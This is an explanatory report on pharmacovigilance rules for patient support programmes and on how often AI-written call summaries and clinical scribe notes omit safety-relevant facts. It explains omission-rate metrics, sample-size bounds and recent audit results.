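# Whether AI Summaries of Patient Conversations Leave Out Drug-Safety Information

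## What must drug companies record from patient conversations, and where do AI summaries come in?

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of information about harms from medicines. The law requires drug companies to do much of this work for the medicines they sell. Some of the information comes from patients who call or message a company about a delivery, an injection pen or an insurance form and mention a rash, a pregnancy or a fall in passing. The company then has to notice the remark, record it and decide whether it needs to be reported to a regulator.

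Software vendors now offer drug companies AI systems that write the record of these conversations. The people and programs that handle the record afterwards may work only from it, so a remark the AI leaves out can be lost before anyone with drug-safety training has considered it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a missing remark leaves no trace in the record that people check, and most of the measurements come from a related field, AI-written notes of medical consultations.

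### Why a single remark matters

Modern pharmacovigilance developed in response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from an international council of medical science bodies, describes how the World Health Organization set up a programme in 1968 through which countries began to share reports on individual patients. Such reports matter because trials are often too small to reveal rare harms. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 94% chance of showing no cases of a harm that affects one user in 50,000. Such a harm may come to light only later, through scattered accounts that patients and doctors give in speech or writing.

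The main definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current text as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued it as final guidance, *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*. Companies had until 18 September 2026 to adapt in the European Union, according to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026).

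An adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a person given a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. It can be a symptom such as dizziness, a disease or an abnormal laboratory result. A suspected adverse reaction is an adverse event where someone sees at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine was the cause. The two categories are nearly the same for reports that patients volunteer, because EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) counts every such report as a suspected reaction, even if the patient does not blame the medicine, unless the person reporting specifically rules the medicine out.

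Patient support programmes follow a stricter rule. These are company-sponsored services that patients enrol in for help with a medicine or condition, and they involve two-way communication. Under the ICH guideline, events from these programmes count as solicited, and the company sends a solicited report to a regulator only if it or the reporter judges it reasonably possible that the medicine caused the event. Words such as "since" and "after" therefore matter, because assessors rely partly on timing to make that judgement.

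Seriousness depends on what happened to the patient. An event is serious if it

- causes death or puts the patient at risk of death at the time;
- leads to a hospital stay or prolongs one;
- causes lasting or significant disability;
- is a birth defect;
- is another important medical event that, on medical judgement, might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

Convulsions can qualify under the last category even if the patient is not admitted to hospital. The most urgent reports concern events that are both serious and unexpected. An event is unexpected if the product's labelling does not list it or describes it differently.

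### What makes a case

An individual case safety report is the structured report on one patient that goes to regulators. It needs four things at minimum:

- an identifiable patient, for which an age group, a sex or a set of initials is enough;
- an identifiable reporter, who may be the patient, a relative or a health professional;
- at least one suspected medicine;
- at least one suspected reaction or adverse event, or one of the special situations described below.

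These requirements are easy to meet. A reporter can stay anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person made the report. "A few patients felt sick" doesn't qualify because it doesn't identify a specific patient. A social-media username alone doesn't qualify either. When one of the four elements is missing, the company should try to obtain it.

The fourth element covers more than harm. The ICH guideline also lists "other observations", usually called special situations in the trade: exposure during pregnancy or breastfeeding, lack of effect, overdose, abuse, misuse, medication error, exposure at work, and use outside the approved purposes. Companies should generally record these even when nobody has been harmed, though whether a regulator receives a report depends on local rules. In some countries, the failure of a contraceptive or vaccine may be reportable even without any other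 symptom. After an exposure during pregnancy, the company should find out how the pregnancy ended and whether the baby is healthy, unless the product is meant for use in pregnancy. So the company has to notice when a patient calling about an address change mentions, as good news, that she has just found out she is pregnant.

In pharmacovigilance, a "safety signal" is information from one or more sources that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and an effect and is strong enough to justify checking. Analysts look for signals across case reports, accumulated monitoring data and the scientific literature. One call is not in itself a signal. Vendors use the word more loosely. Authenticx, which sells software for analysing patient calls, writes "Once a signal is identified" about a remark in a routine conversation. A clearer name for such a remark is a "safety-relevant detail", which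 means anything said in a conversation that could make a case reportable or change how assessors judge it.

### From the call to the regulator

Under the ICH guideline, companies should look for adverse events in everything they receive through a support programme. Roche first counted about 80,000 reports from an American programme that it had not reviewed for them, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting*. In practice, what reviewers can check depends on which version of a conversation they get.

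Speech-recognition software turns telephone calls into transcripts, while chats are already text. In one approach, software then searches the transcript itself. IQVIA's *Addressing the challenges of monitoring unstructured safety data* (2024) describes such a workflow, which the company sells to drug makers. After transcription, language software picks out terms that may indicate an adverse event or a product complaint and marks the time at which each term appears.

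On the other branch, a language model condenses the transcript into a few lines, which go into the customer record, the company's database of its contacts with each person. Authenticx markets call summarisation to patient support programmes as a way to cut manual work. The software firm Sphere Partners describes a similar installation in an undated case study, *Global Health Company boosts customer support efficiency*. Support staff at the unnamed client had been typing their own summaries, and the firm credits generative AI with cutting the time this took by 60%. The case study is weak evidence, but it is a useful reminder that the AI summary often replaces a note that a busy person typed between calls, which also left things out.

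Staff or software then carry out safety triage, deciding which contacts might contain something reportable. If they flag a contact, the company builds a case report. IQVIA's *Discover how AI and ML reduce risk and increase efficiency* describes generative AI also doing part of this step. The AI extracts the patient, reporter, event and product from support interactions and puts them into the electronic format that safety databases use, and people check the result. The company then sends the finished report to the regulator, within 15 days in the most urgent cases.

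If triage uses only the summary in the customer record, even careful later checks can't find what the summary left out. When triage works from the transcript instead, a poor summary loses some context, but reviewers can still identify the case. PwC's *Innovating drug safety* (2025) lists both customer-record notes and call transcripts among the places where adverse events are buried. Nobody appears to have counted how many companies use only the summary for triage.

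Even when software reads every word, people can stop reviewing most conversations. Authenticx reports that one client cut its manual review for adverse events and complaints by about 90%, with 99% accuracy across more than 370,000 interactions. Presumably, no one checked the software's decision on most of those calls. Authenticx also reports that the client's own staff had an error rate of nearly 40% when labelling safety events, mostly false alarms. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. The accuracy figure also combines the events the software found with the calls that contained none, which are probably far more numerous, so it does not measure how many events the software missed.

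Pharmacovigilance already uses summaries. Every full case report can include a narrative, which the ICH guideline describes as a comprehensive, stand-alone "medical story". Whoever writes a narrative already knows that there is a case and what is central to it, whereas an AI summary of a support call is written before anyone has asked whether there is a case. EMA's text sets a different standard for this earlier stage: staff who receive information should pass on an "unbiased and unfiltered report" of it, and the case report should keep the reporter's own words. This wording addresses a company's personnel, so how it applies to an AI summary is open to interpretation, but a summary that omits the adverse event can hardly count as unfiltered.

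### When the summariser also acts

In a January 2026 review, *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance*, Venugopal distinguishes agents from standalone language models by their autonomy. A standalone model mostly produces its answer in one step, while an agent performs tasks, makes decisions, uses tools, keeps a memory and communicates with other agents. A summarisation agent might write the call record, choose a category for it, send it to a queue and close the enquiry. Someone reading a summary can still suspect that it leaves something out, but if the agent also files the call under "delivery" and closes it, there may be nobody reading the summary.

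The deployments that companies have described publicly do not cover that full chain. IQVIA (2025) presents a case study in which automated screening checked a top-ten drug company's patient support audio, chat and text messages for adverse events, complaints and special situations, covering tens of thousands of records in six months. Mills (2026) reported in *Seeking Value* for Newsweek in October that the British drug maker GSK uses AI and conventional automation to classify and prioritize incoming safety reports and send them to specialists. The reports arrive by email, post, fax and other routes.

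GSK's technology contractor Cognizant, which presented the series in which the article appeared, has proposed going much further, with around 40 specialised agents for intake, coding, checking and evidence retrieval. This is still a plan, in which a qualified person would remain in charge of some regulated decisions, while in other workflows the agents would do the work and employees would set thresholds and monitor performance. GSK's system starts from material that somebody has already recognised as a safety report. It can route those reports faster, but it would never receive a remark that had been left out of a call summary.

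### An invented refill call

In this invented example, a woman of 71 takes a blood-pressure medicine and belongs to its maker's support programme, which combines home delivery with a nurse line. (Delivery alone would not count as a patient support programme under the ICH definition, but the nurse line brings in the whole service, including deliveries.) She calls about a refill, gives her name and date of birth, confirms the medicine and strength, and asks whether the parcel can come before she goes away on Friday. While the agent checks, she says she has been a bit dizzy since the doctor put the dose up and fell over in the kitchen last week, but she's all right. The agent says he is sorry to hear it and offers delivery on Thursday.

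The AI system then writes this summary, which is also invented: "Patient called to request a refill. Agent confirmed identity, medicine and 10 mg strength. Patient is travelling on Friday and asked for earlier delivery. Agent arranged delivery for Thursday."

The summary leaves out the adverse event, so it doesn't meet the four minimum criteria for a case report. It includes the other three, a patient, a caller and a product, because a refill needs them too. It is still a good summary of a delivery call, since every sentence is true and a colleague who picks up the file on Wednesday will know what to do.

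The summary omitted the dizziness and the fall, which are both adverse events, and either would have completed the four criteria. It also omitted the dose increase, which gives an assessor a reason to suspect the medicine. A report from a support programme needs such a reason. Neither event is clearly serious from what the caller said, but nobody asked whether she hit her head in the fall or saw a doctor. A safety specialist would ring back to find out, but not if the summary mentioned only the parcel due on Thursday.

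The error here is an omission: a relevant fact established in the source that the summary does not contain. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. The matching virtues are completeness and faithfulness. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and complete if it contains everything in the source that matters. The invented summary is perfectly faithful and, for pharmacovigilance, useless. Other versions of the same record would fail differently:

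| Line in the summary | Does the call support it? | What happens to the safety-relevant details? |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent arranged delivery for Thursday." | Yes | All of them are missing |
| "Patient mentioned some dizziness." | Yes | The fall and the dose increase are missing |
| "Patient went to hospital after a fall; dizzy since dose increase." | No, she mentioned no hospital | All are present, beside an invented one that makes the case look serious |
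| "Patient reported no side effects." | No | All are missing, and the record denies them |

To test whether a summary is faithful, a reviewer checks each statement in it against the call. Testing completeness means starting from the call and deciding what the summary should have included, which depends on who will use the record. Here, the dispatch clerk has everything needed, but the safety team does not, because the record clearly falls short of the ICH guideline's list of what companies should collect.

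The last line of the table is a hallucination, not just an omission, because it says "no side effects" when the caller did report symptoms. It is probably the most damaging of the four versions. If a record didn't mention symptoms, a careful triage reader might still open the recording. "No side effects" makes it look as if the agent asked about side effects and the caller reported none, when the agent never asked.

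## How is an omission rate calculated?

An omission rate is the number of omissions divided by the total number of facts, sentences, whole summaries or errors, depending on what the researchers chose to count. Published figures use at least four such fractions, which can give very different results for the same summaries.

### Four rates from one set of summaries

In an invented example, an AI summarizes 20 support calls. The transcripts contain 2,000 sentences in total, and reviewers have listed 200 relevant facts, ten per call. The summaries leave out 12 of those facts, which the callers stated in 16 sentences. Eight of the 20 summaries have at least one omission. The reviewers also find four hallucinations and no other errors.

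| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts | Omitted facts ÷ relevant facts in the source | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |
| Share of sentences | Omitted source sentences ÷ all source sentences | 16 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8% |
| Share of summaries | Summaries with an omission ÷ all summaries | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Share of errors | Omissions ÷ all errors | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |

The omission rate per sentence falls when callers make small talk, because this adds sentences to the conversation without adding safety information that a summary could omit. If the same callers had talked twice as long about the weather, the rate would be 0.4%. The share of errors that are omissions doesn't measure how often summaries leave information out. If the vendor eliminated the four hallucinations, that share would rise to 100%, even though the summaries omitted no more information than before.

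The share of summaries with an omission doesn't measure how much each one left out, and it soon reaches 100% when conversations are long. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical consultations. The researchers work for Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Clinicians checked 40 reference notes from a public collection and judged that 368 of 2,062 facts (17.8%) were wrongly missing. Every note lacked at least one, so the share of notes with an omission was 100%. An automated check found an omission in 97% of 1,446 notes from the company's own product, so the share doesn't help tell good notes from bad ones.

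A single study can also produce two rates. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors review 450 AI-written notes of mock primary care consultations. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, a rate of 3.45%. The doctors also found 191 hallucinated sentences, so omissions made up 90% of the errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared their audit of three commercial scribes with earlier audits. The share of errors that were omissions differed widely, but the share of notes with an omission was close to that in the one earlier study that had counted the same way.

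Drug safety needs a narrower version of the first rate, called the miss rate, which is the number of adverse events missing from the summaries divided by the number mentioned in the calls. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or the share of adverse events that the summaries keep. If four of the 200 facts in the invented set are adverse events and the summaries drop two of them, the miss rate is 50%, but readers couldn't work that out from the table.

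### Who decides what was relevant?

Each of these rates depends on the list of relevant facts. For the invented refill call, the dispatch clerk's list might have five: the refill request, the medicine, its strength, the Friday trip and the Thursday delivery. The summary includes all five, so its omission rate is zero. If the list also includes the dizziness, the fall and the dose increase, the summary omits three of eight facts, or 38%. A reviewer who lists those three as one fact, "dizzy and fell after dose increase", gets one out of six, or 17%.

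Human annotation is the most direct way to find omissions. Asgari and colleagues had two clinicians check each transcript sentence by sentence and mark any clinically relevant sentence whose content was missing from the note. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The annotation took 50 doctors, and few companies would repeat it every time a vendor updates its model.

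A cheaper method compares the AI text with a reference a person has already written. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as important information that is in the reference, necessary for safe care and missing from the AI version. If the person who wrote the reference also left out the fall, the AI's omission doesn't count. The 40 incomplete notes that Gupta and colleagues' clinicians checked were references of this kind.

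Some researchers skip the list and measure how many words the two texts share, using a score called ROUGE. This is a poor substitute because the score can barely change when a clinical detail is missing. When Gupta and colleagues deleted a modifier, such as "severe" in "severe pain", from 36 notes, the score fell by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the third method, a language model extracts the facts from the transcript, and people or another model check each one against the summary. This method scales well and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a perfect note. But if the extracting model misses a mumbled remark about a fall, and the summary leaves it out too, the omission isn't counted. This risk is presumably greatest when similar models extract the facts and write the summary.

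### Weighting omissions by severity

A plain count of omissions gives a missing hospital admission the same weight as a missing holiday plan. The simplest remedy is to grade omissions by severity. Asgari and colleagues called an omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They classed 286 of the 1,712 omissions (16.7%) as major. Another option is to give each grade a numerical weight and add up the weights of the omitted facts. Dividing that total by the weight of all relevant facts gives a weighted rate.

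Such figures are comparable only if the grades mean the same thing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has two sets of "critical" omissions, one graded on a three-level scale and the other on a two-level scale, and warns against comparing them. Many studies don't assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety.

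The best-known attempt to automate the weighting is MED-OMIT, which Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, designed for the part of a clinical note that records the patient's own account. GPT-4 carried out each step in their tests:

1. The model splits the conversation into small separate facts, such as "the patient has a fever".
2. It checks whether each fact is in the summary. The test is strict, so a summary that says "pain" when the patient said "severe pain" has omitted the fact.
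3. Working from the full conversation, it produces a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to ten conditions that might explain the patient's problem.
4. It rates each fact's importance to that list as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
5. It groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, and then groups them again by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of size S gets a uniqueness score of 1/S. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each gets 1/2. A fact that is the only clue to a rare infection gets 1, even if the infection is unlikely.
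6. Each omitted fact takes the highest of its scores, and the summary's total is the sum over all omitted facts:

Total = Σ max(i, u₁, …, uₖ)

Here i is the importance score and each u is a uniqueness score from one of the groups that contain the fact.

In one of the paper's examples, a 49-year-old woman called Stephanie complains of tiredness and dizziness. The summary omits her low haemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and her trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and lack of shortness of breath (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. An unweighted count would be five, with the cheeseburgers counting as much as the haemoglobin. The total is a weighted count, not a rate, so a long conversation tends to score worse because it has more facts to omit.

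Three doctors checked 330 of the facts. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure is probably inflated, because the doctors saw the model's importance rating before giving their own. They had no suggested answer when judging whether a fact was missing.

MED-OMIT would probably do well on the refill call, since dizziness is the caller's main symptom and would be central to any list of possible diagnoses. It is less suited to events that don't help with a diagnosis. A woman who mentions her pregnancy while changing her address has no complaint to diagnose, so the pregnancy might score 0.1, the same as a cheeseburger. The same could happen to a rash that a doctor has already identified and that has since cleared up, or to a remark that the tablets don't seem to be working. A company has to record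 all three, whether or not they would help a doctor make a diagnosis. Uniqueness scoring has a related problem. If a caller reports nausea and vomiting, either may seem dispensable because the other suggests the same diagnoses, but both belong in the case report.

MED-OMIT was designed to help doctors make diagnoses, so this isn't a fault in it. For pharmacovigilance, the weights would have to come from the reporting rules, and omitting anything that completes a case or makes it serious would score a full point. Even then, the total could hide a missing adverse event, because ten omissions weighted at 0.1 each would give the same score.

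### Why a good average can hide every lost event

Suppose 100 of 10,000 support calls (1%) contain an adverse event. A system that flags nothing is right about the other 9,900 calls, so it is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero because it misses all 100 events. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025), which draws its examples from pharmacovigilance, warns that a system can appear accurate but have little value when the events it looks for are rare.

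An omission rate can also be low when every adverse event is missing. If each of the 10,000 calls contains ten relevant facts, and 100 of those 100,000 facts are adverse events, a summarisation agent could drop every adverse event, keep everything else and look excellent, with an omission rate of 0.1%. A model that has learned to write tidy delivery notes could plausibly make this error, since the adverse event is often unrelated to the delivery.

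Recall is usually paired with precision, the share of a system's alarms that are real. Developers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. CIOMS points out that this treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. In safety triage, a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, so a single F1 score is a poor basis for choosing a system.

### How many events does a test need?

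Recall is calculated only from calls that contain events, so in a test of 10,000 calls, as few as 100 may count toward it. Even a perfect result on a small number of these calls proves little about the omission rate.

Let p be the true miss rate, and suppose the system handles n events independently. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which that chance is 5%:

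(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that catches all of 30 events could still miss about 10% of such events in general use. To put the upper 95% bound at 1%, it has to catch all of about 300 events. With one miss, the same bound requires roughly 475 events. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 events with no misses.

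Drug-safety staff already use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a harm that never appeared in a drug's trials (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). In the paper's example, 6,000 patients are followed for six months with no case of liver failure, and the rule excludes only rates above one per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs at one per 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk many times over without the trials showing it.

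Finding no omissions also means little if nobody searched carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on evidence about drug harms, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the search was. For omissions, reviewers would need to compare the summaries with the calls, because rereading the summaries alone would not show what was left out.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent, and 300 versions of one scripted call about a headache are much closer to one test than to 300. The bound applies only to the mix of events in the test, so a company that wants the same assurance for pregnancies alone needs about 300 pregnancies in its test.

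### Filling a test set with real events

If 1% of calls contain an event, a random sample would need about 30,000 calls to yield 300 events, and someone would have to listen to all of them. Developers therefore enrich the test set, which means adding events until they are far more common than in real life. Enrichment is often the only practical option, but it distorts the results.

Precision falls the most when events are rare. Suppose a checker catches 95% of calls with events and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a balanced test of 300 calls with events and 300 without, it raises 285 true alarms and 15 false ones, for a precision of 95%. On 10,000 ordinary calls, 100 of them with events, the same checker raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, for a precision of 16%.

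Real systems can have very low precision when what they are looking for is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) gives an example from a very different field, medical imaging. Teams competed to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, using a test set that reflected how rare these changes are. At the high recall the organisers required, every team's precision was below 4%.

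Recall doesn't depend on the mix in the same way, but it does depend on which events are in the test. Developers often find events with a shortcut, such as searching transcripts for "side effect" or "rash". CIOMS warns that this can inflate recall, because events that are hard for the shortcut to find are often hard for the AI as well. For example, such a search would miss a caller who says she has "not been right since the new box", and the AI may leave her remark out of the summary for the same reason.

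Planting errors or events by hand has a similar drawback. Gupta and colleagues moved sentences into the wrong section of clinical notes, and their automated checks found 109 of 126 (87%). The same checks found only 13% of the misplaced material that clinicians had marked. The study tested misplacements, not omissions, and the two sets of labels didn't match exactly, but the size of the gap suggests that any test built on planted cases will overstate how many real errors a check can find.

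CIOMS suggests testing precision separately by running the system on a random sample and having people check everything it flags. This takes fairly little work, but it doesn't measure recall, and it has to be repeated for each new version of the model. To estimate recall, people also have to listen to calls that weren't selected using a shortcut.

Suppose a keyword search of 10,000 calls selects 500, in which reviewers find 70 events, and the summaries include 69. The omission rate appears to be 1.4%. The reviewers then listen to a random tenth of the other 9,500 calls and find three more events, one of which is missing from its call's summary. Each of those three represents about ten in the 9,500, so the estimate becomes 11 missed events out of 100, or 11%. If the summary had included that event, the estimate would have been 1%.

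## How often do AI summaries of medical conversations leave things out?

In the largest hand-checked study of AI-written consultation notes, 3.45% of the transcript sentences contained something relevant that the note left out. In a test of five products, the notes left out about a fifth of the facts experts had listed as important. In two other studies, 15% and 18% of notes had at least one omission. All of these figures come from medical consultations, many of them acted, and none from a drug company's support line.

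These figures don't conflict, because some are rates per sentence, some per fact and some per note. But results also differ between audits that use the same denominator, and an experiment from August 2026 suggests that differences between reviewers are a large part of the reason.

### GPT-4 on mock consultations

The 3.45% comes from Asgari and colleagues, all employees of the scribe company Tortus AI, who report no funding for the study. They designed a routine for testing changes to a scribe before clinics use it, and built software for it called CREOLA. The team changes a prompt or a step in the process, has the model write 25 notes and asks doctors to mark the errors. Clinicians on the team then rate the risk of the major errors by how often they occur and how badly they could harm a patient.

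The 450 notes came from 18 such experiments. In one, clinicians wrote the notes, and in another, the model revised notes that already contained errors. The 3.45% is therefore an average over good and bad set-ups, not the rate of any product. It amounts to 3.8 omitted sentences per note, 0.6 of them major.

Hallucinations were rarer, at 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, but the doctors classed 44% of them as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of any single error. But there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), because omissions were much more common overall.

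The prompt made a large difference. Each figure here is a total for 25 notes:

| Change | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding stricter style rules to a structured prompt | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Refining a prompt that fills in fixed fields, over four versions | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |
| Having the model list the facts before it writes the note | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |

The style rules required the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, state whether the patient had drug allergies, and list each medicine with its dose and frequency. The team introduced the rules together, so it isn't clear which helped. Listing the facts first nearly doubled the major omissions and raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25.

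The fall from 61 major omissions to none is based on 25 notes, so by the rule of three, up to about 12% of notes could still contain a major omission. The team also tested its prompts on the same consultations it had used to refine them, so results on new consultations would probably be worse. However, the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are much more capable.

### Products from 2024 and early 2025

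*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful test of what share of important facts a product omits. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They graded the notes against lists of key facts prepared by two clinical experts. The commercial products omitted between 13.3% and 18.7% of the key facts and the free one omitted 34.1%. The average was about 20%, or 26.3% when facts that were wrong or only partly right are included. The researchers declare no competing interests.

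Which facts went missing depended heavily on the product. All five products got 35.8% of the facts right, and all five failed on 4.3%. The remaining 60% were correct in some notes but not in others, so a second product would often have kept what the first dropped. For example, a pregnant patient told the doctor that she was allergic to aspirin, and two of the five products left the allergy out. The test conditions were favourable, with no background noise and a phone about a foot from the loudspeaker.

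*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial products on scripts of 11 real outpatient visits, which residents and researchers read aloud. The residents found 127 errors in 44 draft notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, or 2.5 and 1.5 omissions per note. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe, and omissions made up 86% of the errors, according to Fox and colleagues.

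The 18% figure comes from real patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, in July and August 2024. The 31 participating doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. For 64 of the rated notes (18%), the doctor said the draft left out something they would have included. Hallucinations were less common, affecting 41 notes (11.5%).

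The doctors considered the omission potentially serious in seven of the 356 notes (2%). One of those seven left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. A patient who said the same thing on a support line would be reporting two adverse events and a possible reason to suspect a medicine.

The doctors in the pilot were volunteers who judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They couldn't notice that a remark was missing if they had forgotten it, so the 18% figure may well be too low.

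Doctors rarely report such problems unprompted. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent through the app for Abridge, an AI scribe, between June 2024 and October 2025. Of 50,123 visits, 467 (0.93%) led to a comment. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never sent one, while one doctor sent 151.

After excluding 77 comments unrelated to safety, Dai and colleagues sorted the rest by topic. Medication errors accounted for 18.5%, and 15.1% concerned discussions that the note had left out or recorded poorly. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often notes are wrong. But if Abridge's notes left things out anywhere near as often as those in the Davis pilot, doctors commented on only a small fraction of the omissions. A drug company that relied on its staff to report bad summaries could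 expect to hear about very few of them.

### Three scribes in the summer of 2026

Fox and colleagues have the most recent figures. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and did the study without outside funding. They collected notes from three unnamed commercial scribes in June and August 2026.

The scribes wrote up 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, from the same public collection that Asgari and colleagues had used. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. AI models then did most of the checking:

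1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The researchers dropped the 7,780 that the model itself had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they had any defensible reason to.
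4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

About one in ten candidate errors, 618 in total, were verified. Because several searches could find the same error, Fox and colleagues estimate that these represent roughly 265 distinct errors. At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). On a separate severity scale, 476 of the 617 graded findings were rated critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's care.

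Omissions accounted for 143 of the 618 findings, and 15.4% of notes had at least one omission (12.0% to 19.0%). That rate is close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found with real patients. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the methods were very different.

The 31.3% figure depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations and 13.5% for a small set that one of the researchers wrote without deliberate traps. The overall figure also includes invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a linked patient record would probably have prevented. Without these invented details, it is 24.8%. Rates for the products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but this isn't a fair ranking because one product received transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

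Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A doctor on the research team agreed that 20 of 21 accepted candidates were errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. It is hard to tell which, because the samples included so few rejected candidates.

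### How the reviewer changes the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the review step affected their result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, under a more lenient instruction to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of errors |
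|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The new, more lenient instruction raised the share of possible errors that were accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. About a quarter of the notes contain an error under the strict standard and nearly all do under the lenient one, but neither figure is the true rate. The lenient reviewer accepted every error that the strict panel had accepted and 889 more, many of which a busy doctor might never bother to correct. Switching to a different model under the same strict instruction alone doubled the share of notes with an error.

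Human reviewers also differ. Fox and colleagues cite two 2026 studies by Bergman and colleagues. In one, run by a scribe vendor on its own product, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. In the other, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates of hallucination also vary, with *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* citing published rates for medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%.

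This helps to explain why audits put omissions anywhere between 23% and 90% of all errors:

| Study | Who or what wrote the notes | Omissions as a share of errors | Another measure of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4, 2023 version | 90% | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 86% | |
| Biro and colleagues | Two products | 83% and 54% | 2.5 and 1.5 per note |
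| Anderson and colleagues | Five products, 2024–25 | 76% | About 20% of key facts |
| Taylor and colleagues | One product, 2024 | 45% | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Three products, 2026 | 23% | 15.4% of notes |

The drop in this table from 90% of errors being omissions to 23% in a few years is more likely due in large part to how the errors were reviewed than to better summaries. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing remark belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to refute each candidate can usually argue that it didn't. The strict panel accepted 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the 1,284 candidates from the search for omissions. At the higher rate, that search would have produced about 316 verified omissions instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest category.

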